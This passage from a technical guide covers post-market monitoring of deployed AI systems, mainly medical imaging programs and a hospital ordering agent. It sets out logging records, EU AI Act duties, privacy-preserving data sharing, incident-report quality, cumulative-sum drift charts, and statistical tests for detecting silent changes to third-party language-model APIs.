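A provider can avoid much of the matching work by deciding in advance what to store each time its system produces an output. The next table shows such a record, with invented entries, for the pneumonia program and for an agent that orders hospital supplies. The agent runs on a language model and calls two outside tools, a stock database and a supplier's ordering service.

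| Field | Pneumonia program | Ordering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 October 2026, 09:14:32 | 5 October 2026, 06:00:11 |
| Site | Hospital 17, X-ray room 2 | Hospital 17, main store |
| AI version | Program 4.2.1 | Agent 1.8, language model of August 2026 |
| Decision threshold | 0.30 | A person must approve orders above €500 |
| Connected components | X-ray software 7.3, archive 5.1 | Stock database 12.0, ordering service "not reported" |
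| Input quality | Image complete, age missing | Stock count 26 hours old |
| Score or output | 0.27 | Order for 40 boxes of gloves, €380 |
| Action taken | No flag, but the doctor diagnosed pneumonia | Order sent, then cancelled by the storekeeper |
| Linking identifier | Examination 7F3A | Task C20D, step 3 |

The component versions are the entry that providers are most likely to leave out. Suppose the pneumonia program flags 10% of images from machines with the old software and 30% from machines with the new, and a tenth of all images come from updated machines. The overall rate is then

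0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%.

A provider that sees only the total might attribute the two-point increase to a bad winter. If it can sort the records by version, it will see 10% for one version and 30% for another. In the Scottish mammography study, the image headers already contained the version, so recording it may take very little effort.

The record should state "not reported" when a supplier gives no version. An empty field is ambiguous, because the component may have no version number, the program may have failed to read it, or nobody may have tried.

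The action taken is usually the hardest field to fill, because it happens later and is recorded in another system. In the example, the doctor diagnosed pneumonia after the program had failed to flag the image. The diagnosis is in the hospital's reporting software, and somebody has to use the identifier to link it to the program's record.

A single request to an agent can lead to dozens of tool calls, so each call should have its own record, with identifiers for the task and the step that triggered the call. Timestamps alone are not enough to establish the sequence of steps. If an ordering service's clock runs three seconds slow, for example, its confirmation can appear to come before the order. A researcher cited by Rao and colleagues similarly points out that nobody can record the state of every agent in a large group at the same instant, because messages take time to travel.

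It also helps to store what each tool returned. The agent in the example ordered too many gloves because the stock count was a day old. By the time anyone investigates, the database will show the correct count, and without a record of the old one, the mistake will look like the agent's.

Storage is rarely a good reason to skip the record. If 100 hospitals each take 200 chest X-rays a day and the record for each X-ray is 500 bytes, the total is 10 megabytes a day. Full transcripts of an agent's work are much larger and more likely to contain something confidential.

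The identifier has to link records without revealing who the patient is. The hospital can do this by combining each patient number with a secret key and converting the result into a code that nobody can practically reverse. The same patient always gets the same code, so the records still match. The key prevents someone from identifying patients by computing the code for every possible patient number. Without a key, a computer that tested a billion numbers a second could try all ten billion ten-digit numbers in ten seconds. If every hospital uses its own key, the provider can't follow a patient from one hospital to another, which protects privacy but hides some outcomes.

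### What the AI Act requires deployers and providers to log

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will make part of this record compulsory once they apply. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations where the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's post-market monitoring, and to the deployer's own monitoring.

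The article lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches a database for a face seen by a camera. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. The list doesn't include software versions, and a provider could record all four items without knowing that a police force had replaced its cameras.

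For other high-risk systems, the content of the log depends on what counts as relevant. An authority could argue that the pneumonia program has to log the version of the X-ray software because the provider cannot monitor the program properly without knowing it. The provider could answer that Article 12 concerns events in its own system, and the update happened in somebody else's. The authority's argument seems stronger when the version arrives with the image, because the program then receives evidence of the update. It is much weaker for a component whose version the program has no access to.

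The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. They must report a serious incident to the provider immediately. They must also keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

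Article 26 does not require a deployer to send those logs to the provider routinely. Article 72 mentions data that "may be provided by deployers", which permits sharing without requiring it. The provider must therefore collect data that the hospital has no equally clear duty to supply.

A provider can partly solve this through the instructions for use, which it writes and which deployers must take measures to follow. For example, it could instruct hospitals to report every software update on their X-ray machines within two days. It is unclear how much a provider can demand this way, and a hospital might buy a less demanding product instead. The instructions also do not bind the company that makes the X-ray machines.

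Article 26 also requires deployers to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that they control the data. A hospital that decides when to install new X-ray software arguably has some control over the images, so it has a reason to ask whether the AI program can handle them.

Six months is too short for some purposes. Doctors may not find a cancer that a screening program missed until the next screening round, two or three years later. By then, a hospital that kept its logs for the minimum period would have deleted the relevant entry. The rule that the retention period must suit the system's purpose supports keeping screening logs longer, though data protection law may support deleting them sooner.

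Some companies may be unable to find their logs. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most midsize companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the data. A provider can run a simple test by asking each new customer to retrieve one week of logs before the system goes into routine use.

### Privacy, trade secrets and police data

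Deployers often have good reasons for not sharing records. Rao and colleagues cite two legal ones: activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent, and promises to business customers may also rule out sharing. Removing names does not fully solve the problem. The NIST study also cites a warning that the times and details of agents' activities could help an outsider identify users.

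For many purposes, the provider only needs totals. For each version of the X-ray software, a hospital could send the weekly number of images, how many the program flagged, how many had no patient age, and how many scores fell into each tenth of the scale. With two software versions in use, that is 26 numbers instead of about 1,400 patient records. Hospitals should send counts rather than medians, because the provider can add up counts from all its hospitals but can't combine medians that way.

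Totals lose detail, and privacy rules can remove more. Hospitals often withhold very small counts because they could identify someone. If a clinic takes 40 X-rays in the first week after an update and the program flags four, a rule against reporting counts below five would hide that figure when the provider most needs it. The provider can combine two weeks of counts, which delays the answer, or combine several clinics, which makes it less specific. Researchers cited in the NIST study call this the "privacy vs. granularity trade-off".

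Local computation recovers some of the lost detail. If the provider suspects that the new software affects only patients over 80, it sends a query to each hospital. The hospitals run the query on their own records and return two totals, so no patient's record leaves the hospital. This works only if all the hospitals store their records in the same format, and someone at each hospital should check what the query does.

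Someone also has to review the queries together, because two answers can combine to reveal one patient's result. If one query shows that the program flagged 31 of 212 patients, and another shows that it flagged 30 of the 211 who are under 100, anyone who knows who the one centenarian is learns that the program flagged that person. A hospital can reduce this risk by keeping a list of the queries it has answered and refusing any new query that differs from an earlier one by only a few patients.

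Trade secrets are a different problem because the information belongs to a supplier. Workshop participants told NIST that much relevant information is proprietary and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. But a provider rarely needs to know how a manufacturer's image processing works. It could ask for the version number, the release date, whether the update changes how images look, and a set of exposures processed with both the old and new software. The provider can then run its program on both sets and measure how much the scores change. A manufacturer that sells a competing AI program may refuse even this request, and sharing information between competitors raises other difficulties.

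Whatever the parties agree should go into the contract, because the Act leaves so much open. For a hospital, useful terms would cover:

- which fields it supplies, in what format and how often;
- how long it keeps the full records;
- how much notice it gives before updating a connected device;
- who may run queries, and who approves them;
- what it receives in return.

The last term is easy to forget. A hospital gains little from sending data that only the provider uses, but it may value a quarterly comparison of its figures with those of similar hospitals.

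Sensitive operational police data is excluded from both the provider's monitoring and the deployer's duty to monitor and report. The legal definition, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* page, covers operational data on preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes, if disclosing it could jeopardise criminal proceedings.

That definition doesn't cover everything the police hold. Disclosing a camera's software version or the number of times a program crashed would seldom endanger a trial, so a provider can reasonably ask for them. To measure accuracy, a police force could run the provider's test images of volunteers through its installed equipment and return only the share of correct matches. This would reveal a problem caused by new cameras only if those cameras had photographed the volunteers, so the force would have to take new pictures after each change. The test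 would also reveal little about how officers act on a match in a real investigation.

### What published audits reveal about access

The August 2026 review by Davis and colleagues suggests that auditors, like providers, are limited by the data they can access. The team searched six academic databases in November 2024 for documents in which words for AI appeared close to words for auditing. They did not search for "system integration audit" because few authors use the term. Two reviewers voted on each document, and all three reviewers discussed any disagreement. The reviewers independently coded a third of the 58 documents they kept, then the lead reviewer coded the whole set.

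Davis and colleagues group the audits by whether they examine connections between stages of one AI system (such as its data and its model), between one system and its surroundings, or between two or more AI systems. Only about a quarter of the documents describe outside vendors participating directly, and nearly three-quarters use an internal approach. Audits that covered several AI systems usually examined the supplied model and the finished product separately. The supplier and the company that built on its model rarely worked together to trace a problem between the model and the product.

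Six of the 58 documents assess compatibility, which can be as simple as checking that connected parts run matching software versions. The drug company AstraZeneca relied on outside partners for some of its data and models, which limited what the company and its auditors could examine in an audit of its AI development. Auditors of the hiring platform Pymetrics examined only one product, partly because they lacked access to the others.

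Davis and colleagues argue that trade secrets are a poor excuse, since other industries have them too. They point to a shared international audit programme for medical devices, which gives regulators full access to the systems it covers. This is a good argument for giving access to authorities and independent auditors, but a less convincing one for giving a provider information from a scanner company, because the provider has no public duty of confidentiality and may be a competitor.

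The figures cover work published up to late 2024, most of it proposals. Companies may share more in private audits than academic databases show. Davis and colleagues partly acknowledge this, warning that their search could under-represent industry.

### Incident reports as a source

Incident reports need no data-sharing agreement, and in the United States anyone can read them. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Hospitals and importers must also file reports, and patients can choose to.

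Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes how David Lyell's team analysed 266 safety events involving AI devices, reported over six years. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events, but problems with how people used the devices were more likely to harm patients. A provider that logs only scores would miss both kinds of problem, which is a reason to include input quality and the action taken in the minimum record. The true share of failures that begin with the input could be quite different from 82%, because the analysis covers only reported events and a failed scan is much easier to notice than a subtly wrong score.

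Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the quality of the reports. They linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A system that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor dominate the set. Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but their breakdown by product category shows less concentration, with the two largest categories accounting for 63% and the four largest for 82%. By either measure, the database contains almost no information about most AI devices.

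A high number of reports does not show that a device is bad. Babic and colleagues point out that nobody knows how often people used each device, and that some manufacturers may simply be more diligent about reporting.

Basic facts are often missing, and more often than in reports on medical devices in general:

| Field | Missing, AI devices | Missing, all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
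| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The counts in the paper give about 65% for the second row, not 73%. That is still well above the general figure.) Without a place and a date, a provider cannot match an event to an update at a particular hospital. Even with all four of these fields, the provider would not know which software the connected devices were running.

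The categories can mislead too. Two of the 943 reports are classed as deaths, both of people who used the blood-glucose monitor. One family later made clear that the death was unrelated to the device, and nothing indicated that the device was involved in the other death.

Other researchers have found it hard even to tell whether AI played a part. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports on devices that use AI. AI may have contributed to the safety issue in 108 of them, and another 148 contained too little information to decide. The coding system adds to the difficulty because the standard scheme used in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) puts AI and ordinary software together in one of its 27 main categories of device problem.

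Most devices never appear in incident reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reported events among 691 devices, all concerning 36 of them. The other 655 may still have had problems, because a malfunction is reportable only if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. A change like the one in Scotland, whose immediate effect would have been more women called back, might never have qualified. Incident reports are better at revealing abrupt failures that users can see, such as the drained insulin pumps.

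A provider can make the complaints it receives more useful than these by having the product attach the minimum record automatically. The provider then has the time, the site and the versions even if the person who complained never responds. Babic and colleagues quote one report in which a glucose-monitor user refused to troubleshoot with the manufacturer, and another in which the user did not reply to repeated attempts at contact.

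## Detecting a change in behaviour

Complaints and incident reports reach a provider only after somebody has noticed a problem. The provider can detect problems sooner by monitoring four signals: statistics on the system's inputs, how often it gives each output, its answers to fixed test cases, and its confirmed performance (how often its answers match the ground truth). Only confirmed performance measures harm directly, but in breast screening it can take years to reveal a change. The other signals can reveal a change within days, but often cannot show whether it matters.

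### The four signals

| Signal | Usual response time | Needs ground truth? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | Hours to days | No | Changes in anything nobody measures, or in what the right answer is |
| Output rates | Days to weeks | No | New errors that leave the overall rate the same |
| Reference inputs | Minutes after each re-run | No, only the earlier outputs | Changes upstream of the point where the test cases enter |
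| Confirmed performance | Months to years | Yes | Recent changes and small ones |

*Input statistics* describe what goes into the system, such as the average brightness of its images or the share of records with no age. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health-care organisation, tracks the inputs of a model that predicts which chronically ill patients will need hospital care. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that this monitoring detected a shift in the results of one blood test in mid-2023. The test was one of 48 inputs, and the paper implies that it carried too little weight to alter the predictions.

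Such monitoring works faster when more data arrives. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for governing medical AI, compares 34 inputs with a reference set. Its developers tested whether it could tell one hospital's patients from another's. Its AUC was 0.82 with batches of 25 patients and 1.00 with batches of 100, but the preset alarm caught every batch from the other hospital only when batches reached 500 patients. The alarm did not go off for any of 100 batches from the original hospital, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Most software updates would probably change the data less than a move to another hospital does.

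Monitoring input statistics can also miss a drop in performance. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a simulated change lowered a classifier's precision (the share of its positive answers that are correct) from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the input monitors gave a reliable warning. One raised occasional alerts across the 22 inputs, but these also occurred before the change and did not track its size. False alarms are common too. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that a shift in the input images does not always make a model perform worse. The paper suggests also tracking the model's confidence, which tends to fall when performance does, though a model can be confidently wrong.

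An *output rate* is the share of cases that get a particular answer, such as a recommendation to recall. Kelly and colleagues reset their thresholds after about two weeks, based mainly on the recall rate, long before anyone could have confirmed the program's accuracy on those women. But an output rate can stay the same while accuracy falls. For example, a program might flag 110 of every 1,000 women both before and after an update, but find 8 of the 9 who have cancer before it and only 5 after it.

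*Reference inputs* are fixed cases that the provider reruns at intervals, comparing each result with the previous one. The provider doesn't need to know the correct answers to make this comparison. If a program always gives the same score to the same image, a single changed score shows a change in the program, its server or the software libraries it uses.

Test cases can detect changes only in the parts of the system they pass through. Stored mammograms have already left the X-ray machine, so re-running a thousand of them after the Scottish upgrade would have produced the same scores as before. To test the machine as well, someone has to X-ray a physical test object and send the image through the archive to the program. Hospitals already use such objects, called phantoms, to check image quality. But a phantom imitates a breast poorly, so a steady score on one is only weak evidence that patients'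 scores are steady.

### A cumulative-sum chart

The Scottish recall rates are easy to tell apart on a monthly plot, but a provider monitoring a live service would not want to wait a month. With a *cumulative-sum chart*, a method the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, the provider can update the evidence after every case.

In this example, which uses rates close to those in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, the program recalls 11% of women before an upgrade and 30% after it. The chart's total starts at zero, rises by 1.00 with each recall and falls by 0.24 with each non-recall, but never goes below zero. An alarm sounds when the total reaches 8. If the first six results are recall, no recall, no recall, recall, recall and no recall, the successive totals are 1.00, 0.76, 0.52, 1.52, 2.52 and 2.28.

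The points measure how much better a 30% rate explains each result than an 11% rate does:

ln(0.30 / 0.11) ≈ 1.00 for a recall, and ln(0.70 / 0.89) ≈ −0.24 for a non-recall.

The average movement per screen is therefore

- 0.11 × 1.00 − 0.89 × 0.24 ≈ −0.104 at the old rate, so the chart keeps falling back to zero;
- 0.30 × 1.00 − 0.70 × 0.24 = +0.132 at the new rate, so it climbs.

For an alarm limit *h*, a standard approximation gives the average number of screens before an alarm:

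- after the change, (*h* − 1 + e^(−*h*)) / 0.132, which is about 53 when *h* = 8;
- with no change, (e^*h* − *h* − 1) / 0.104, which is about 29,000.

Both true figures are slightly higher, because the formulas leave out how far the last recall takes the total past 8. An alarm can reasonably be expected after about 50 to 60 screens. The Scottish service screened about 1,550 women a month on five units, or 310 on each if they shared the work equally. At that rate, a chart for one unit would raise the alarm within a week of the upgrade and give a false alarm about once in eight years.

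This chart cannot detect a fall in the recall rate, which is more dangerous than a rise. A second chart can test for a fall from 11% to 4% by adding 0.076 for each non-recall and subtracting 1.01 for each recall. With the same limit, it needs about 220 screens to detect the fall, or three weeks at one unit. It is slower because non-recalls are common at both rates, so each one adds little evidence.

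The recall rate can also change because the mix of patients has changed. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, adjusted for this in a trial on past chest X-rays from the UK's National Health Service. They first estimated how likely the AI was to report each finding in a patient of a given age and sex, then used charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. If the AI would normally report a finding in 5% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, a report adds 0.64 to the doubling chart for a younger patient but only 0.43 for an older one. An influx of older patients therefore moves the chart less than it would without the adjustment. The researchers acknowledge that age and sex describe a patient only roughly, and neither AI product was updated during the study. The trial shows that the charts can run inside a hospital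 without ground truth, but not how many real changes they would detect.

### Splitting the records by configuration

The chart works this well only if it covers cases from a single configuration. Suppose the service keeps one chart for all five units and one unit gets the upgrade. The pooled recall rate becomes

(4 × 11% + 30%) / 5 = 14.8%.

At that rate, the average movement per screen is 0.148 × 1.00 − 0.852 × 0.24 ≈ −0.057. The chart still drifts down, even though one woman in five is screened on a machine that has nearly tripled the program's recall rate. An alarm now depends on a chance run of recalls. The same kind of approximation gives an average wait of about 1,800 screens, or five weeks of the whole service's work, and a nearly one in five chance of no alarm for two months. A chart for the upgraded unit alone would take about five days to raise an alarm.

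Retuning the pooled chart to detect 14.8% would help somewhat, but the provider would have to know in advance how many units were going to change.

The data is best split by software version, if the minimum record contains it. The provider can start a new chart when a version first appears and compare the new version's rate with the old one's. If the provider doesn't know the version, it can still keep a chart for each unit, which is how the Scottish jumps were found.

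### How long confirmed performance takes

Suppose an upgrade reduces a program's sensitivity from 91% to 85%, which is roughly the gap between Mia and the first human reader in Scotland. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in a test at the usual 5% significance level, the provider needs this many cancers both before and after the upgrade:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.91 × 0.09 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.91 − 0.85)² ≈ 460.

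The Scottish data contained 450 screen-detected cancers in 55,916 screens, or one in 124. At that rate, finding 460 cancers would take about 57,000 screens. The whole service would need just over three years after the upgrade to reach that number, and a single unit would need fifteen years. Over those 460 cancers, the program would have missed about 28 more than at its old sensitivity. The cumulative-sum chart needed only 50 to 60 screens, but it was used to detect a much larger change in something far more common than cancer.

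Even where the outcome is common, the true answers arrive late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* modelled a service that handled 300 cases a day and whose inputs shifted a little further every 1.7 days. When the true answers arrived a week late, the inputs had shifted several more times before an alarm was raised.

A provider that relies on staff agreement with the AI alone as quick ground truth could record a steady improvement while its program stays the same or gets worse. Luis and colleagues also tested this measure, by having four readers at each of two hospital trusts accept or reject the AI's results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement was stable at one trust, but at the other it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to their fitted model. The readers may have learned when to trust the AI or stopped checking it carefully, and the researchers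 could not tell which. No individual reader's change was large enough to cross the limits on the charts.

### False alarms

A drawback of splitting the records is that every chart can give a false alarm. If 100 hospitals each have three X-ray units and every unit handles 1,000 screens a month, the provider has 300 charts covering 300,000 screens a month. At one false alarm in every 29,000 screens, the provider will get about ten a month.

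Raising the alarm limit is surprisingly cheap. The time between false alarms grows exponentially with the limit, while the delay in detecting a real change grows only in proportion to it:

| Alarm limit | False alarms from 300 charts | Screens to detect a rise from 11% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | About ten a month | 53 |
| 10.3 | About one a month | 71 |
| 12.8 | About one a year | 90 |

The bargain is worse for small changes, which already take a long time to show up.

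Monitors that run a separate statistical test each day or week usually use the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. A monitor with 34 inputs, such as *AEGIS*, would test each one at 0.05 / 34 ≈ 0.0015 instead of 0.05. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in one round of tests below 5%, but makes the monitor less sensitive to changes in each input. A more lenient approach limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. It makes sense when checking an alarm takes little effort, since a provider with twenty alarms may not mind if two are false.

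The correction also has to cover repeated testing over time. One test at the 5% level, run daily on independent data, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) criticises the usual practice of evaluating detectors in one-off tests, because engineers start to ignore frequent alerts or switch them off.

Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts they used, and they accept that some of their signals may be due to chance. They found four signals across both AI products, including a rise in reports of one lung abnormality and a fall in reports of calcium in the aorta. They had set each chart's false-alarm probability at about 5% for the whole study. Charting 20 findings for each of the two products, in both directions, would take 80 charts, which at that rate would be expected to produce four false alarms.

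These calculations all assume that cases are independent, but real cases often are not. For example, a clinic may invite women from one district this week and another the next. Kelly and colleagues saw substantial variation from week to week and warned that it makes drift hard to detect. Ignoring this dependence can also cause many false alarms. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) describes detectors whose alarm thresholds were set on data that had been shuffled, removing any pattern over time. On two real data streams in their original order, these thresholds gave false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs. Thresholds set on data in its original order removed the false alarms but left the detectors almost unable to pick up a real fault. A provider should therefore set its limits using several months of its own records, in the order they arrived,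 and check how many alarms those limits would have raised.

### Pooling sites that share a configuration

Detecting a small change takes more data than one site can collect quickly. To distinguish a recall rate of 13% from one of 11%, with the same significance and power as before, a provider needs about 4,100 screens in each group. One unit with 310 screens a month would take more than a year to collect that many. Twenty such units that had all installed the same update would take about three weeks.

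The provider can split units by version and still pool those running the same new version. Pooling them strengthens the signal, which mixing in old units would dilute. Because hospitals have different normal rates, the provider should compare each hospital's rate with its own past rate and then combine the differences. Otherwise the pooled rate could rise just because busier hospitals with high recall rates updated first.

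A pooled chart will miss a fault at one site, such as a badly adjusted machine, so the provider needs a chart for each site as well. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement, in which a separate program monitors the outputs at each hospital and a further step combines the programs' signals. The design has so far been tested only in a simulation using real breast images.

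### What comparisons of drift detectors have found

Providers can buy or download many ready-made drift detectors. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) compares several that need no ground truth, using two public models for finding disease in chest X-rays. The researchers altered the X-rays in 30 ways, including changes to brightness, blur and resolution. Each test compared 200 altered images with 200 normal ones.

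A detector that monitored the model's internal representation (the numbers from which its last layer calculates the outputs) flagged 97% of the alterations, while one that monitored the outputs flagged only 52%. Both gave false alarms in one or two of every 30 tests on unaltered images.

The researchers then changed the model's internal numbers directly, in a way that left every output the same and so would not have affected any patient's result. The internal detector raised an alarm all six times, while the output detector never did.

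They also added a fixed amount to the model's raw score for every image, which left the ranking of patients unchanged. This closely resembles the score shift that probably caused the Scottish jump. The internal detector caught five of the six shifts, and the output detector caught three. In a follow-up with two newer types of model, the output detector caught all four of the larger shifts, while the internal detector caught none of the six. The detectors' performance therefore depended heavily on the model, and neither can replace a simple count of how many patients the system flags.

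Badea and colleagues also asked which signal best predicted the damage an alteration did. The average shift in the predicted probabilities was the best predictor of errors in those probabilities. It predicted this damage with less than half the error of assuming that every alteration had the average effect. But it did worse than that assumption at predicting losses in AUC. A provider therefore has to decide which kind of deterioration it is worried about before it picks a detector.

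The alterations were artificial, and both main models missed the study's own quality requirement of an AUC of at least 0.75, scoring 0.73 and 0.71. The researchers used the models anyway and disclosed the shortfall. In the follow-up, the newer models met a lower requirement and also had AUCs above 0.75, which makes it less likely that poor models explain the main finding.

Other comparisons point to similar weaknesses outside medicine. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), detectors that used no ground truth often did well when inputs changed but poorly when only the correct answers changed. The poor performance is unavoidable because nothing these detectors observe has changed. The correct answers could change this way if, for example, a hospital adopted a stricter definition of pneumonia.

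A detector with a high published detection rate can also have a high false-alarm rate. *What Changed?* (2026) tried to adjust several common detectors so that they gave no false alarms on unchanging data, then tested them again. Two gave false alarms at every setting. A third, Page–Hinkley, which is closely related to the cumulative-sum chart, avoided them only with a threshold so high that it missed every change in one standard set of artificial data. A newer method, designed so that users can check it as often as they like, gave no false alarms but took 20% longer to respond. When a vendor quotes a detection rate, the buyer should ask for the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

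### Testing a language model that another company runs

A provider whose product runs on another company's language model may not be told when that model changes. It can use the reference-input method, sending the same prompts at intervals and comparing the answers. Because a language model's answers to the same prompt vary even when the model has not changed, the provider has to compare two sets of answers.

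Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a formal test. It lines up two answers and counts the positions where they have the same token (a word or part of a word). The test statistic is

*D* = agreement within the old answers + agreement within the new answers − 2 × agreement between old and new.

Suppose two old answers match in 20 positions on average, two new ones also match in 20, but an old and a new one match in only 14. Then *D* = 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12, whereas an unchanged model would give a value near zero. To judge whether 12 is large, the provider can shuffle the old and new labels many times and recalculate *D* each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 12 or more, the provider concludes that the model has changed.

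With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test developed by Gao and colleagues had a median chance of 77.4% of detecting compressed or watermarked versions of a model. It was poor at detecting a mild reduction in the model's numerical precision. When they applied it to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published version. Each check cost less than a dollar, so monthly checks are affordable, but hourly checks would be expensive.

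Later methods are far cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends only the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. It uses the probabilities that some services report for each possible token. These vary slightly between identical requests, but their averages are stable enough to reveal very small changes to the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the reply. It searches for prompts to which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, because a slight change to the model will often make one of them more likely.

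The 2026 method uses several prompts to reduce false alarms. If an unchanged model is equally likely to give either of two answers to a prompt, it gives the same answer three times in a row with probability 1/4. The probability of this happening by chance on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000. With hourly checks, a rule this simple would still produce eight or nine false alarms a year, so in their live trial the researchers counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

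The table compares the methods on sets of models that the researchers altered slightly. AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test result than an unchanged one. Costs are for a year of hourly checks at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year | Needs token probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing, as tested in 2025 | 0.670 | $146 | No |
| Probability tracking (2025) | 0.915 | $0.14 | Yes |
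| Model equality testing, best 2026 setting | 0.88 | $67 | No |
| Evenly split prompts (2026) | 0.9 | $2.20 | No |

The 2025 and 2026 results come from slightly different sets of models, and the developers of the newer methods ran both comparisons. The older test did worse in these comparisons than in the paper that introduced it, partly because many of the alterations were tiny.

Each of the newer methods works on only some services. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach in 2025 reported token probabilities. In the 2026 study, a search of up to 2,000 prompts found evenly split prompts for about three-quarters of 131 services.

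Both methods found apparent changes in live services. Over more than four months, probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 services, or 0.86 per service per year. The two companies that replied to the researchers' questions said they could not share details, and one, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were false alarms. In the 2026 trial, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the company had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

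The newest test, from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), gives a clear significance level. It is designed for customers who buy access through a reseller and suspect they are getting a cheaper model. The customer prompts the model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, because models differ in which options they choose most often. A provider could use the same test to compare a service's current answers with its past ones.

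Suppose a model picked the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 earlier answers and now picks it in 17 of 50. A chi-squared test gives a probability of about 0.0003 that an unchanged model would differ this much. The method then combines the results of five prompts. If the other four show nothing unusual, the combined probability is about 0.0013, so this one prompt is enough to flag a change at the 5% level.

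A check takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048, after a one-off collection of 5,000 reference answers that costs $0.06 to $0.96. For the four models in the cost analysis, Miao and colleagues report more than 99.5% correct decisions. That figure is a weak measure of false alarms because they tested each model against fifteen substitutes and only one unchanged copy of itself, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would lower the score by only 0.3 percentage points. A provider that ran the test daily at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year. It could use a stricter level, or repeat the test before acting on an alarm.

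None of these tests identifies the cause of a change in behaviour. Miao and colleagues found that different settings could trigger an alarm even when the model was the same. Such an alarm can still be useful to a provider, because a hidden instruction that the supplier adds may affect the provider's product as much as a new model would.

A test can also miss a change. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used model equality testing on resold services, warns that the test covers only the prompts in the sample. A fault may also affect only some requests. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they degraded 16% of requests to one model. At that rate, the fault would have affected only two or three of 15 test requests on average.

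The cheap tests are therefore most useful for deciding when to run a more expensive one. The provider of the hospital ordering agent could check the underlying model for changes every hour for a few dollars a year. If a check signalled a change, the provider could run the agent on 200 saved inventory scenarios for which the correct orders are known, and see whether it still orders the right number of gloves.

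## Finding the cause and correcting it

An alarm shows that a system's behaviour has changed, but the provider needs to know why before choosing a repair. A new threshold may correct a rise in recalls caused by new scanner software, but if recalls rose because more women have cancer, the same threshold would make the program miss some of them.

It makes sense to examine existing evidence before running experiments. If patients may be at risk, the provider or hospital should first limit the harm, for example by suspending the system, and then investigate.

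### The order of investigation

1. Match the onset of the change to the change records.
2. Compare the sites that changed with those that did not.
3. Replay stored inputs.
4. Swap one component at a time.

An alarm always comes some time after the change it detects, so the investigator has to estimate when the change began. On a cumulative-sum chart, a reasonable estimate is the last time the total was zero. The investigator can then list everything that changed at the site shortly before that time, but each item on the list is only a possible cause. If ten components each receive two updates a year, an update arrives every 18.25 days on average, and the chance that a search covering one week finds at least one unrelated update is 1 − e^(−7 / 18.25) ≈ 0.32, or about one in three. The real cause may also be missing from the records, or it may have been present for weeks and done little harm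 until something else changed.

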